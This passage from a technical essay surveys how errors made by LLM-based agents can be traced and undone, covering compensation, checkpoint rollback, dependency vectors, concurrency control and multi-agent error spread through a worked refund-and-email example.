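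The guarantee holds only if every compensation eventually succeeds. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* therefore requires the system to retry a failed compensation until it works or a person resolves the problem. Repeating a compensation must be harmless. It must also be safe for a request and its compensation to arrive in either order, since a delayed request may reach a service after its own cancellation. The $480 refund doesn't meet these conditions because its compensation is a new charge, and retrying that charge won't help if the customer refuses to pay.

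### The case for acting first

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) brought compensation to agents built on language models. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2005 system by Unruh and colleagues, built for an older kind of software agent, that combined compensation with retries but left developers to write most of the recovery code.

When Patil and colleagues wrote, people usually checked a model's code or tool calls before running them. The team argued that it is often better to let the agent act and have a person check the result, which is easier to judge than the code. If the result is wrong, the person can undo the action. For actions that can't be undone, the team proposed limiting the agent's access to keep the possible damage tolerable. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not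 give the agent access to a bank account.

The GoEX software can get the undo step for a web service from a list that developers supply, or it can ask the model to write one. It records whether each reversal worked, so the model should be wrong about a given service at most once. For databases, the model can write a command that reverses the change, which lets other users keep working but may go wrong. Alternatively, GoEX can keep the database transaction open until the user decides, which is reliable but slower. Keeping the transaction open is really a hold, since the change is not yet final.

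GoEX has a model write the reversal of an action, then tests the reversal on a small copy of the database before offering it to the user. But the model also writes the copy, so one misunderstanding could affect the action, the reversal and the test. Patil and colleagues describe a design and working software but do not measure how often the reversals succeed.

They recognize that an email can be unsent only for a short time, and that feedback may come after other work already depends on the error. They also concede that it may be better to check the process than the result for an audit report. The release agent's refund is more like the audit than the cake, because a manager who looks at the result sees $480 in the right customer's account. Checking results works well for a message sent to the wrong person, because the error is visible, but poorly for a payment made for a false reason.

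### Who chooses the repair

Later systems differ mainly in how they choose a repair and what causes them to start it. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) relies heavily on models. It pairs each step of a plan with an action that compensates for it, such as cancelling a hotel booking, and keeps a graph of which steps depend on which. After a failure, it uses the graph to decide which steps to compensate for and in what order. It also saves the model's reasons for each decision, because the model may have lost track of them by the time a repair is needed.

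In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested four models on four planning problems. In one, a family was planning Thanksgiving dinner when the father's flight was delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive, left too little time to prepare the side dishes and moved dinner past its deadline, although the prompt stated all these constraints. Their system, SagaLLM, saves each person's location, next move and constraints outside the model, and separate checking agents use them to revise the plan. The example supports saving constraints before a repair, but this repair only changes a schedule, which is a different problem from offsetting a payment or an email.

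Robust Agent Compensation, or RAC, depends less on the model's planning. It logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it goes backward through the log and offsets every completed call. Developers can list the compensations in the agent's settings or add a label to the tool's Model Context Protocol description, which otherwise has no place for one. If they do neither, RAC asks a model for the compensation. It did this in most of the team's experiments, so the results depend partly on model judgment.

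Perera and colleagues tested RAC on simulated customer service with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Business | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | 100% | 99% |

In these percentages, a run counts as successful if the agent either finished the task or handed it to a person without leaving side effects. In telecom, RAC completed 99% of the tasks, while SagaLLM completed 2% and the plain agent 1%. SagaLLM's perfect telecom score therefore came almost entirely from handing tasks to a person without side effects.

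In a harder test that required real repair, the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the plain agent in none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all three failed in all three runs. These are too few runs to rank the methods, but they show that each can fail even when only two bookings need to be cancelled.

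A system can also make far too many repairs. In a scheduling task with a permanently broken machine, SagaLLM kept making new plans and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. Perera and colleagues had to fix SagaLLM's published code before testing it, so the version its developers used might have done better.

RAC has two weaknesses that matter for outgoing actions. The first is that if it can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. The team chose this rule because many harmless operations, such as printing a line of text, have no reverse. But an email has no reverse either, so RAC would continue without compensating for it. An operator who has already classified the tools could have RAC report every irreversible action to a person instead. The second weakness is that RAC compensates for every step in the log, including correct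 ones.

In cloud operations, a system can often measure whether a change has made things worse. STRATUS, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses several agents to find and fix faults in cloud services. Its rule, transactional no-regression, lets a group of changes stand only if the service is no worse than before. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the changes and STRATUS tries another fix. On two sets of test problems, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) likens this rule to a rollback mechanism and notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds. The rule also depends on how STRATUS measures "worse". A check of the servers alone would have let the release agent's faulty version stand.

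*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's conversation and its working folder together. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint, restore both, and take along a note about what went wrong. The system treats network requests and calls to outside services as irreversible, so it doesn't try to reverse them. It restores the results of calls made before the checkpoint from the log instead of repeating the calls. Calls made after the checkpoint have still happened, so the note should list them, or the agent may make them again.

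AgentRewind raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8% on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4. When 50 failed runs were restarted from the point where they had got stuck, agents that could rewind recovered in 30% of the runs, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue.

Removing parts of the system showed what the improvement depended on:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
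| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the files is therefore not enough, because the agent also has to drop its abandoned conclusions and keep a record of why they failed. However, the tasks made problems unusually easy to notice. After every submission, the agent received a description of the first requirement it had not met, which an agent with a silent error would not get.

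Few systems offer even this much. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey, or about 6%, expose any rollback mechanism. Some of the 27 restore a stored fact, some compensate for a half-finished workflow, and some undo an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think the figure is almost certainly too high for outside effects alone. Popular tests of agents give developers little reason to build such mechanisms. AppWorld and τ-bench check whether an agent's action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

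### When somebody notices late

An agent's software can start a repair as soon as a booking fails, but a silent error goes unrepaired until somebody notices it, and by then the repair may be much harder.

An action may be easy to reverse only for a limited time. In Colombo and Pace's bookshop, a customer may pay a fee for cancelling early, but gets only an apology once the courier has left. The release agent's deployment has a similar limit because the card reservations it left uncollected expire after about a week. At minute 40, staff can still collect on every order. If the accountant had found the mistake after ten days, the reservations from roughly the first three days would have expired, and the company would have had to ask those customers to pay again.

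Later work may also depend on the error. A finance report might include the refund, or another employee might write a guide for customers about the double charge. Offsetting the refund corrects neither the report nor the guide. If other agents have used the result, the repair also has to cover the work they based on it.

The repair can go wrong too. A correction may not reach everyone who received the false message. If the system repeats the charge to recover the mistaken refund, the customer pays twice. Each compensation therefore needs the same safeguards as the original action, including an idempotency key, a check before release and a record of the outcome. Atomix's comparison, described earlier, showed that compensation alone can't protect against messages that should never have left.

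Repair is most awkward when the agent that made the mistake designs it. If somebody tells the release agent only that customers are complaining about its email, it may conclude that the apology was too brief and offer them a refund. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs. Agents responded to a problem in 34 of them but removed even part of the error in only 4. Restoring the agent's state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, and the restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

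Before an agent plans any repair, somebody should correct the original agent's mistaken belief and confirm the correction with evidence that agent did not use. A person or a different program can then choose the compensating actions. The original agent may still help draft a message or list the affected orders once its memory contains the corrected fact.

### Tracing a false belief to its actions

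When the accountant reports that the shop never charged anyone twice, the company has to find everything the agent did because of the supposed double charge. Ding and colleagues point out that a system can do this only if it recorded the information behind each action when the action happened. An ordinary log of tool calls lists the refund and the email but doesn't link them to the billing log.

The following list combines the records that SagaLLM and RAC keep with the links that Ding and colleagues call for:

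| Record | Entry for the release agent's refund | Use in the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The belief, its source and the time | "The shop charged 1,200 customers twice", from the billing log at minute 0 | Identifies the mistake |
| Later beliefs that depend on it | "This customer is owed $480" | Finds conclusions to withdraw |
| The action and the beliefs behind it | Refund $480 because the customer is owed it | Finds actions to reconsider |
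| The exact request, key, receipt and recipient | $480, with the payment service's receipt number | Confirms what happened, and to whom |
| The compensation, what it requires and its deadline | A new charge, with the customer's consent | Determines what is still possible |
| The status of the repair | Not started, waiting for consent, paid or refused | Prevents repeated or forgotten repairs |

The company starts with the false belief and follows the links forward until it finds no more beliefs or actions. It then checks whether other evidence still justifies each action. If the shop had owed the customer $480 for a separate reason, the refund could stand. If nothing else justifies an action, the company chooses a compensation for it, or sends it to a person if no compensation exists. It runs dependent compensations in reverse order.

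The links between beliefs and actions are the hardest to record. If the software links an action to everything in the model's prompt, a search for the effects of one false belief may return hundreds of actions that the belief didn't influence. If it links an action only to the reasons the model gives, the search may miss some affected actions, because a model's explanation doesn't always match what influenced its choice. The operator can first check the actions whose stated reasons include the false belief, then search the wider set for actions that could do serious harm.

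Recording sources can also prevent some mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* rates it the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 failed runs, more runs than for any other control. Most of these involved invented facts, which the system could have rejected for having no source. The release agent's belief did have a source, so recording it would help with the repair but would not have prevented the mistake.

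### Repairing the release agent's four actions

At minute 40, staff stop the agent and block its access to the shop, payments, email and the public page. They undo the deployment first because its harm grows for as long as the shop fails to collect money, and they have the old version running again at minute 45. They can depart from strict reverse order, which would put the announcement first and the deployment last, because restoring the old version doesn't depend on withdrawing the announcement.

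The new version handled 40 orders worth an average of $60. Staff collect the reserved money for 38 of them, but two customers have since closed their cards, which leaves $120 unpaid.

The payment service can no longer stop the refund. An employee explains the two lines in the customer's banking app and asks permission to charge the $480 again. If 70% of customers would agree, the expected loss is $144.

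Staff replace the announcement with a correction at the same address, so anyone who follows an old link finds the correction. If they deleted the page instead, those readers would find only copies of the old text. The accountant checks the correction email against the bank statement before it goes out, and the outbox sends it only to customers who received the original. If 60% of the 1,200 customers read the first email, and 60% of those read the second, 288 people will still believe the shop overcharged them.

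Staff time in this example costs $40 an hour, and 60 customers write back, each needing ten minutes of attention.

| Action | Repair | Direct cost | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Restore the old version and collect the reserved money, 2 hours | $200, including the unpaid orders | Two customers with unpaid orders |
| Refund | Explain and request a new charge, half an hour | $164, including the expected loss | An annoyed customer |
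| Email | Send a correction, 1 hour, and answer replies, 10 hours | $440 | 288 misinformed people, some of whom may call their banks |
| Announcement | Publish a correction, half an hour | $20 | Copies, and readers who never return |

Finally, the company restores the agent to minute 0 and adds a note on how to read the billing log. Without the note, the agent might make the same mistake again.

The direct costs come to $824, or about $41 per run at the 5% error rate assumed earlier. Comparing the billing log with the bank statement first would catch 60% of the mistakes and save about $25 per run, but the comparison and the delay together would cost up to $48. On direct costs alone, the company should act first and repair later. But the manager earlier estimated the total harm from the four actions at $32,480. If that is roughly right, nearly all the harm would remain after any repair, and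 the comparison is easily worth its cost.

The answer may be different for the deployment alone. Suppose the bank comparison will run anyway and finish at minute 20. Holding the deployment until then costs $7.50 in delay and saves at most $6 in expected repair costs, because the $200 repair is needed in 3% of runs. If $200 covers all the harm, the company should release the new version at minute 5 and restore the old one if the comparison fails.

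## When several agents build on one another's unreleased work

In the examples so far, the agent that made the mistake also acted on it. Companies also divide jobs among several agents that pass results to one another. Suppose a customer's $480 subscription is due for renewal. Agent A sets the renewal price, agent B drafts an offer at that price, and agent C emails the offer to the customer. A misreads the price list and sets the price at $400.

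When somebody finds the mistake, B's draft becomes an orphan, because it depends on a price the company has withdrawn. B followed its instructions correctly, and nothing in the draft looks wrong. If C's email is still in the outbox, the company can cancel it. If the email has already gone out, it is an orphaned action, and the company has to honor the $400 offer or send an awkward correction.

### Dependency vectors

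To cancel the right email, the outbox needs a record that the email depends on A's price, even though A never sent C a message. Elnozahy and colleagues describe how processes can track such indirect dependencies. Each process numbers its state intervals and keeps a dependency vector, a list with one number for every process. A process's own entry is the number of its current interval, and each other entry is the number of the latest interval of that other process on which its state depends. A sender attaches its vector to every message, and the receiver raises any of its own entries that are lower than the corresponding entries in that vector.

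Suppose each agent starts a new interval when it receives a message or begins a task. C has already queued an email about an earlier, correct offer.

| Event | Vector (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| C queues the earlier email | (2, 4, 1) |
| A sets the price at $400 | (3, 0, 0) |
| B receives the price and drafts the offer | (3, 5, 0) |
| C receives the draft and queues the new email | (3, 5, 2) |

C's new vector begins with 3 because B passed on A's number along with the draft. When the company withdraws A's interval 3, every state or action whose first entry is 3 or more becomes an orphan. B therefore returns to interval 4 and C to interval 1, and the outbox cancels the new email. The earlier email's first entry is 2, so it can stay in the outbox.

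The vector also provides a release test. Let V[j] be the latest interval of agent j up to which someone has checked all its work. An action with vector D may leave if

D[j] ≤ V[j] for every agent j.

If V is (2, 5, 2), the earlier email can leave, but the new one has to wait because nobody has checked A's interval 3. For crashes, V would list the intervals the system can recover. Requiring a check as well extends this test in the same way that it extends the no-orphans condition.

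After the rollback, A continues from interval 2, so its corrected price also comes from interval 3. A delayed message based on the $400 price would then seem to depend on the corrected price. To prevent this, the survey uses an incarnation number, which goes up each time a process restarts.

A system can also attach only the sender's own interval number to each message. This reduces overhead during normal operation, but the system then has to combine the records of all the processes to find indirect dependencies, which delays both output and recovery. AI agents' messages are often long enough that a full vector would add little to their length.

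### How one withdrawal causes many rollbacks

Suppose A had also sent the price directly to C before B's draft arrived. C then depends on the price both directly and through the draft. When the company withdraws the price, A announces the withdrawal to everyone. B rolls back and announces its own rollback. If B's announcement reaches C first, C discards the draft but keeps the price, and may start a new email from it. C then has to roll back again when A's announcement arrives.

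In a longer chain, the number of rollbacks can double with each agent. If agent 0 makes the mistake and messages arrive in the worst order, every other agent rolls back once for agent 0's announcement and once for each rollback announced by the agents between it and agent 0. Agent 1 rolls back once, agent 2 twice, agent 3 four times (1 + 1 + 2), and agent i 2^(i−1) times. Agent 10 would roll back 512 times because of one wrong price. This worst case is unlikely, but every unnecessary rollback can lead to new model calls that the company has to pay for.

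The remedy is to announce only the original failure. C doesn't need to hear about B's rollback, because C's own vector shows that it depends on A's interval 3, so C can go straight back to its last unaffected state. Alternatively, B can attach A's announcement to its own, so that C learns of both at once. Either way, no agent rolls back more than once for the same failure. With AI agents, the announcement should also include the correct price, or C may find the wrong $400 price elsewhere and use it again.

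### Where to put the checks

The company can check every result before the next agent uses it. It can also let the agents share unchecked work, track the dependencies and run the checks while they work. Or it can check everything after C has finished. In all three cases, the email stays in the outbox until the checks are complete.

Suppose each agent works for 10 minutes, and one reviewer needs 6 minutes to check each result. Each result has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer catches every mistake.

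| | Check every handoff | Share unchecked work and track it | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email leaves if nothing is wrong | Minute 48 | Minute 36 | Minute 48 |
| Email leaves if A's first price is wrong | Minute 64 | Minute 52 | Minute 84 |
| Agent work discarded if A's first price is wrong | 10 minutes | 16 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Average work discarded in a first attempt | 1.4 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 4.3 minutes |

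Sharing unchecked work gets the email out 12 minutes sooner than checking every handoff, and on average it wastes only about half a minute more of the agents' work. Checking only at the end wastes the most because the company has no dependency records and has to redo everything, even if only C made a mistake. But it is the easiest to set up, and the reviewer can see problems that appear only when the pieces are combined. If a single six-minute comparison of the finished offer with the price list is enough, the email also leaves at minute 36.

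The company could also use Sherlock to choose which results to check. But as Ro and colleagues explain, Sherlock first needs example workflows from each new domain, with correct final answers, and a company with newly installed agents may not have any yet.

A check at a handoff must also be able to reject the work. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) put 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems and tested each system on tasks it normally solved. One fault, called blind trust, was an instruction to accept other agents' input without checking it. With this instruction, MetaGPT, which writes software in a fixed sequence of roles, solved none of these tasks.

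Table-Critic, in which one agent answers questions about tables and another criticizes the answers, still solved 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with the stronger GPT-5. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5 following the bad instruction more strictly. Criticism helped much more when the fault was in the plan. Table-Critic then kept over 89% of its successes, while MetaGPT kept as little as 43.8%. This comparison is rough because the two systems did different kinds of tasks.

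Fixed holds are worse than checks in a chain of agents because the delays add up. If each agent holds everything it sends for 40 minutes, the price reaches B at minute 50, the draft reaches C at minute 100, and the email leaves at minute 150. If only the email is held, it leaves at minute 70. For ten agents in a row, the times would be 500 and 140 minutes.

The inner holds add no protection for the customer, since B and C can still roll back. At best, they keep B and C from wasting 20 minutes of work on a wrong price. The company should therefore treat its agents as one system and hold only what leaves it, as Remus and xsyncfs do with ordinary programs.

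### Redoing only the affected work

A dependency vector marks more work as affected than necessary. If A then sets another customer's price in interval 4, the vector marks that price as dependent on interval 3 too, and the company discards both.

*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps more detailed records of which data each step read, including data that decided whether the step would run. When a user changes something, such as the budget in a plan, REVISE finds the steps that read it and everything that used their results. It stops or repeats those steps and keeps the rest. REVISE holds outgoing actions until it has checked for further changes. If C had looked up the customer's address while waiting for the draft, REVISE could keep the address, because the lookup never read the price.

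On an application built with LangGraph, REVISE made 56.0% fewer model calls than restarting the whole workflow, and 43.6% fewer than repeating everything from the first affected step. On another framework, LLMCompiler, it made 40.6% and 31.3% fewer. None of the 15,939 test runs released an outdated result, though 15,000 of them came from a single load test. Users would notice less of a difference, because saving work doesn't shorten a run much when other steps still take as long. On LangGraph, the median time to finish was only 5.9% shorter than with repeating everything from the first affected step.

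REVISE's savings depend on detailed records. In all 48 cases where these were missing, it recovered in the same way as a full restart. *CausalFlow* (2026), which tests repairs to failed runs, avoids the problem by treating each step as dependent on all the earlier ones, so it has to rerun everything after the step it changes.

REVISE also has an advantage because a user tells it what has changed. Somebody who discovers A's mistake would first have to enter the right price as a revision. Many revisions also affect most of the later work. Qi and colleagues examined 20 revisions from real coding sessions and found only six in which a separate branch of work seemed unaffected. They chose the sample to identify types of revision, so it doesn't show how common each type is.

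Few other projects report comparable figures. Ding and colleagues found that none of the 27 works with a rollback mechanism in their survey reported how often recovery succeeded, how much state it lost or how much overhead it added.

### When agents change the same records

Agents can also interfere with one another without exchanging messages. Suppose B reads the $400 price from a database and starts drafting an offer. While B is drafting, A corrects the price to $480, so B's finished offer contains the old price. Locking the record only during each read and each write wouldn't prevent this, because A makes the correction between B's read and B's write.

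Mohammadi and colleagues deal with this in Atomix by ordering the work on each resource separately. A task T may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r in R(T).

Here e(T) is task T's number in the overall order, and R(T) is the set of resources that T has read or might change. A resource's frontier reaches a number only when every lower-numbered task that uses the resource has finished.

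If A's correction is task 11 and B's offer is task 12, the offer has to wait until the correction is complete. Atomix then detects that the price has changed since B read it, and B has to start again from $480. Tasks that use other prices don't have to wait.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four agents working on retail orders. In one version, some agents tried to cancel an order while others tried to change its delivery address. In the other version, each agent had a different order. The table gives averages, from 100 runs for each method and version:

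| Method | Conflicts per run, same order | Wait, same order | Wait, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| One lock for the whole workflow | 0 | 112.3 ms | 44.9 ms |
| A lock for each call | 4.91 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| No protection | 4.97 | 0 ms | 0 ms |

Both parts of the method were necessary. Removing the test for outdated data led to 4.87 conflicts per run. Using one shared frontier instead of one per resource led to no conflicts but raised the wait to 113 milliseconds. When agents worked on different orders, the wait under a single shared lock grew with the number of agents, reaching about 2.4 seconds with 64 agents, while Atomix still had no wait.

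The five conflicts per run are a poor guide to how often agents would collide in practice, because the researchers deliberately gave the agents contradictory jobs on the same order. A fixed pause also replaced the model's thinking time. In a version that called GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, unprotected agents had three conflicts per run in groups of four and seven in groups of eight, while agents using Atomix again had none.

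A stronger model might think for a minute instead of a fraction of a second, so a lock on the whole workflow would hold up the other agents for much longer. Atomix would probably have to repeat more work, because the data would have more time to change, and the waiting times in the table don't include repeated work. Agents using Atomix sometimes wait too. In another GPT-4o-mini test, which also included tool failures, they waited 635 milliseconds per run, compared with 1,651 under a workflow lock. All these tests ran on one computer with a single program keeping the order, so they don't show how well the rule would work across several machines.

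The rule also depends on correct information about the tasks. When the researchers deliberately advanced the frontier too early, all 200 trials committed in the wrong order, and when they never advanced it, all 200 got stuck.

Atomix still needs the operator's own check to catch a wrong price. The company has to run that check before A's task commits, or put all three agents' work into one transaction. Otherwise Atomix treats the $400 as settled and lets B and C continue.

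### Influence without a label

In the survey's model, processes affect one another only through messages, so the system can attach a vector to everything that passes between them. AI agents often also share notes, documents and long-term memory. Suppose B writes in a shared file that this year's renewal is "a sixth cheaper than last year". C reads the file and promises the customer a one-sixth discount by email. The email depends on the $400 price, but a search for "$400" won't find the email, and the file carries no vector.

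In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define dependence by meaning instead of wording. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without the claim. They placed errors in groups of agents and estimated the chance that an agent with an error passes it to a given neighbor in one round. The estimate was 0.92 in a chain and 0.37 in a decentralized network.

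The lower rate in the network gave little protection, because each agent received the error from several others. If k neighbors have the error, an agent's chance of adopting it in a round is 1 − (1 − 0.37)^k, which is 75% for three neighbors. In the fitted model, 98% of the agents in the network ended up with the error. Agents dropped it at an estimated rate of at most 2.5% per round. A layer that traced individual claims through the messages kept the error out of the final state in at least 89% of runs.

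Software can also try to find missing links afterward. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) presents StateGraph, which uses past interactions to reconstruct how beliefs and plans support one another. It tests each link by working out what would follow if the supporting fact were different. The results are promising, but they come from 50 constructed cases.

The choice between a broad record of everything an agent has read and a narrow record of the reasons it gave also depends on whether the action has left the system. If agents talk to one another often, the broad record soon shows every agent's work as depending on every other agent's. The broad record still suits actions waiting in the outbox, because canceling a sound email only delays it. For emails already sent, the narrow record is the better starting point, because a needless correction would confuse customers.

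Even a correct label doesn't show that the whole message arrived. A may send "$400, provisional until finance confirms", and B may receive only "$400". Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disrupted communication between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Among the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% produced no immediate warning, but the share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing.

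With these faults, flat workflows completed 53.0% of tasks and sequential ones 3.3%, mostly because later agents in a flat workflow could sometimes get the evidence by another route. Zhou and colleagues found that switching to a flat workflow rescued 19% to 27% of the failed runs, while switching to another model rescued less than 5%. Whoever checks C's email should therefore open the original price list rather than rely on what B passed on.

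### Agents that belong to other firms

Suppose the customer is a company whose purchasing agent, D, reads C's email. D is part of the outside world for the shop, because the shop can't make D roll back and has no record of what D does with the offer. The email must therefore pass the full release test before D receives it, even though sending it may look like another handoff between agents.

D may also act faster than a person would. It could order 50 subscriptions at $400 within seconds, before the shop's accountant has seen the email. If D's company has an outbox too, a correction might arrive while the order is still waiting there, but the shop can't count on that.

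Holds on both sides also slow any negotiation. If each company holds every message for 40 minutes, three offers and three replies take four hours, not counting the agents' own work. The companies could instead agree that an offer stays provisional until a stated time and that D won't act on it before then. That would let the shop withdraw a wrong price, but only if the other company keeps its promise.

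Sharing a database leads to similar trouble. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can return an agent's local files and programs to an earlier state and reverse its changes to a remote database. Before each change, the system saves the old values needed to reverse it, and it refuses changes that it can't reverse. In the paper's tests on system and database administration, this added only 1% to 3% to task time.

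However, Guo and colleagues guarantee a consistent result only if nobody else affects the data the agent can read or change. If the shop and its customer use the same price table, Planarian can restore the $480 price, but D may already have read $400 and placed an order. If D's company has edited the same row since then, restoring the old value could erase that edit. Within one company, the operator can often avoid this by giving each agent its own part of the database. Two companies that share a price table need both agents to read the same rows, so the shop has to check A's price before writing it there.
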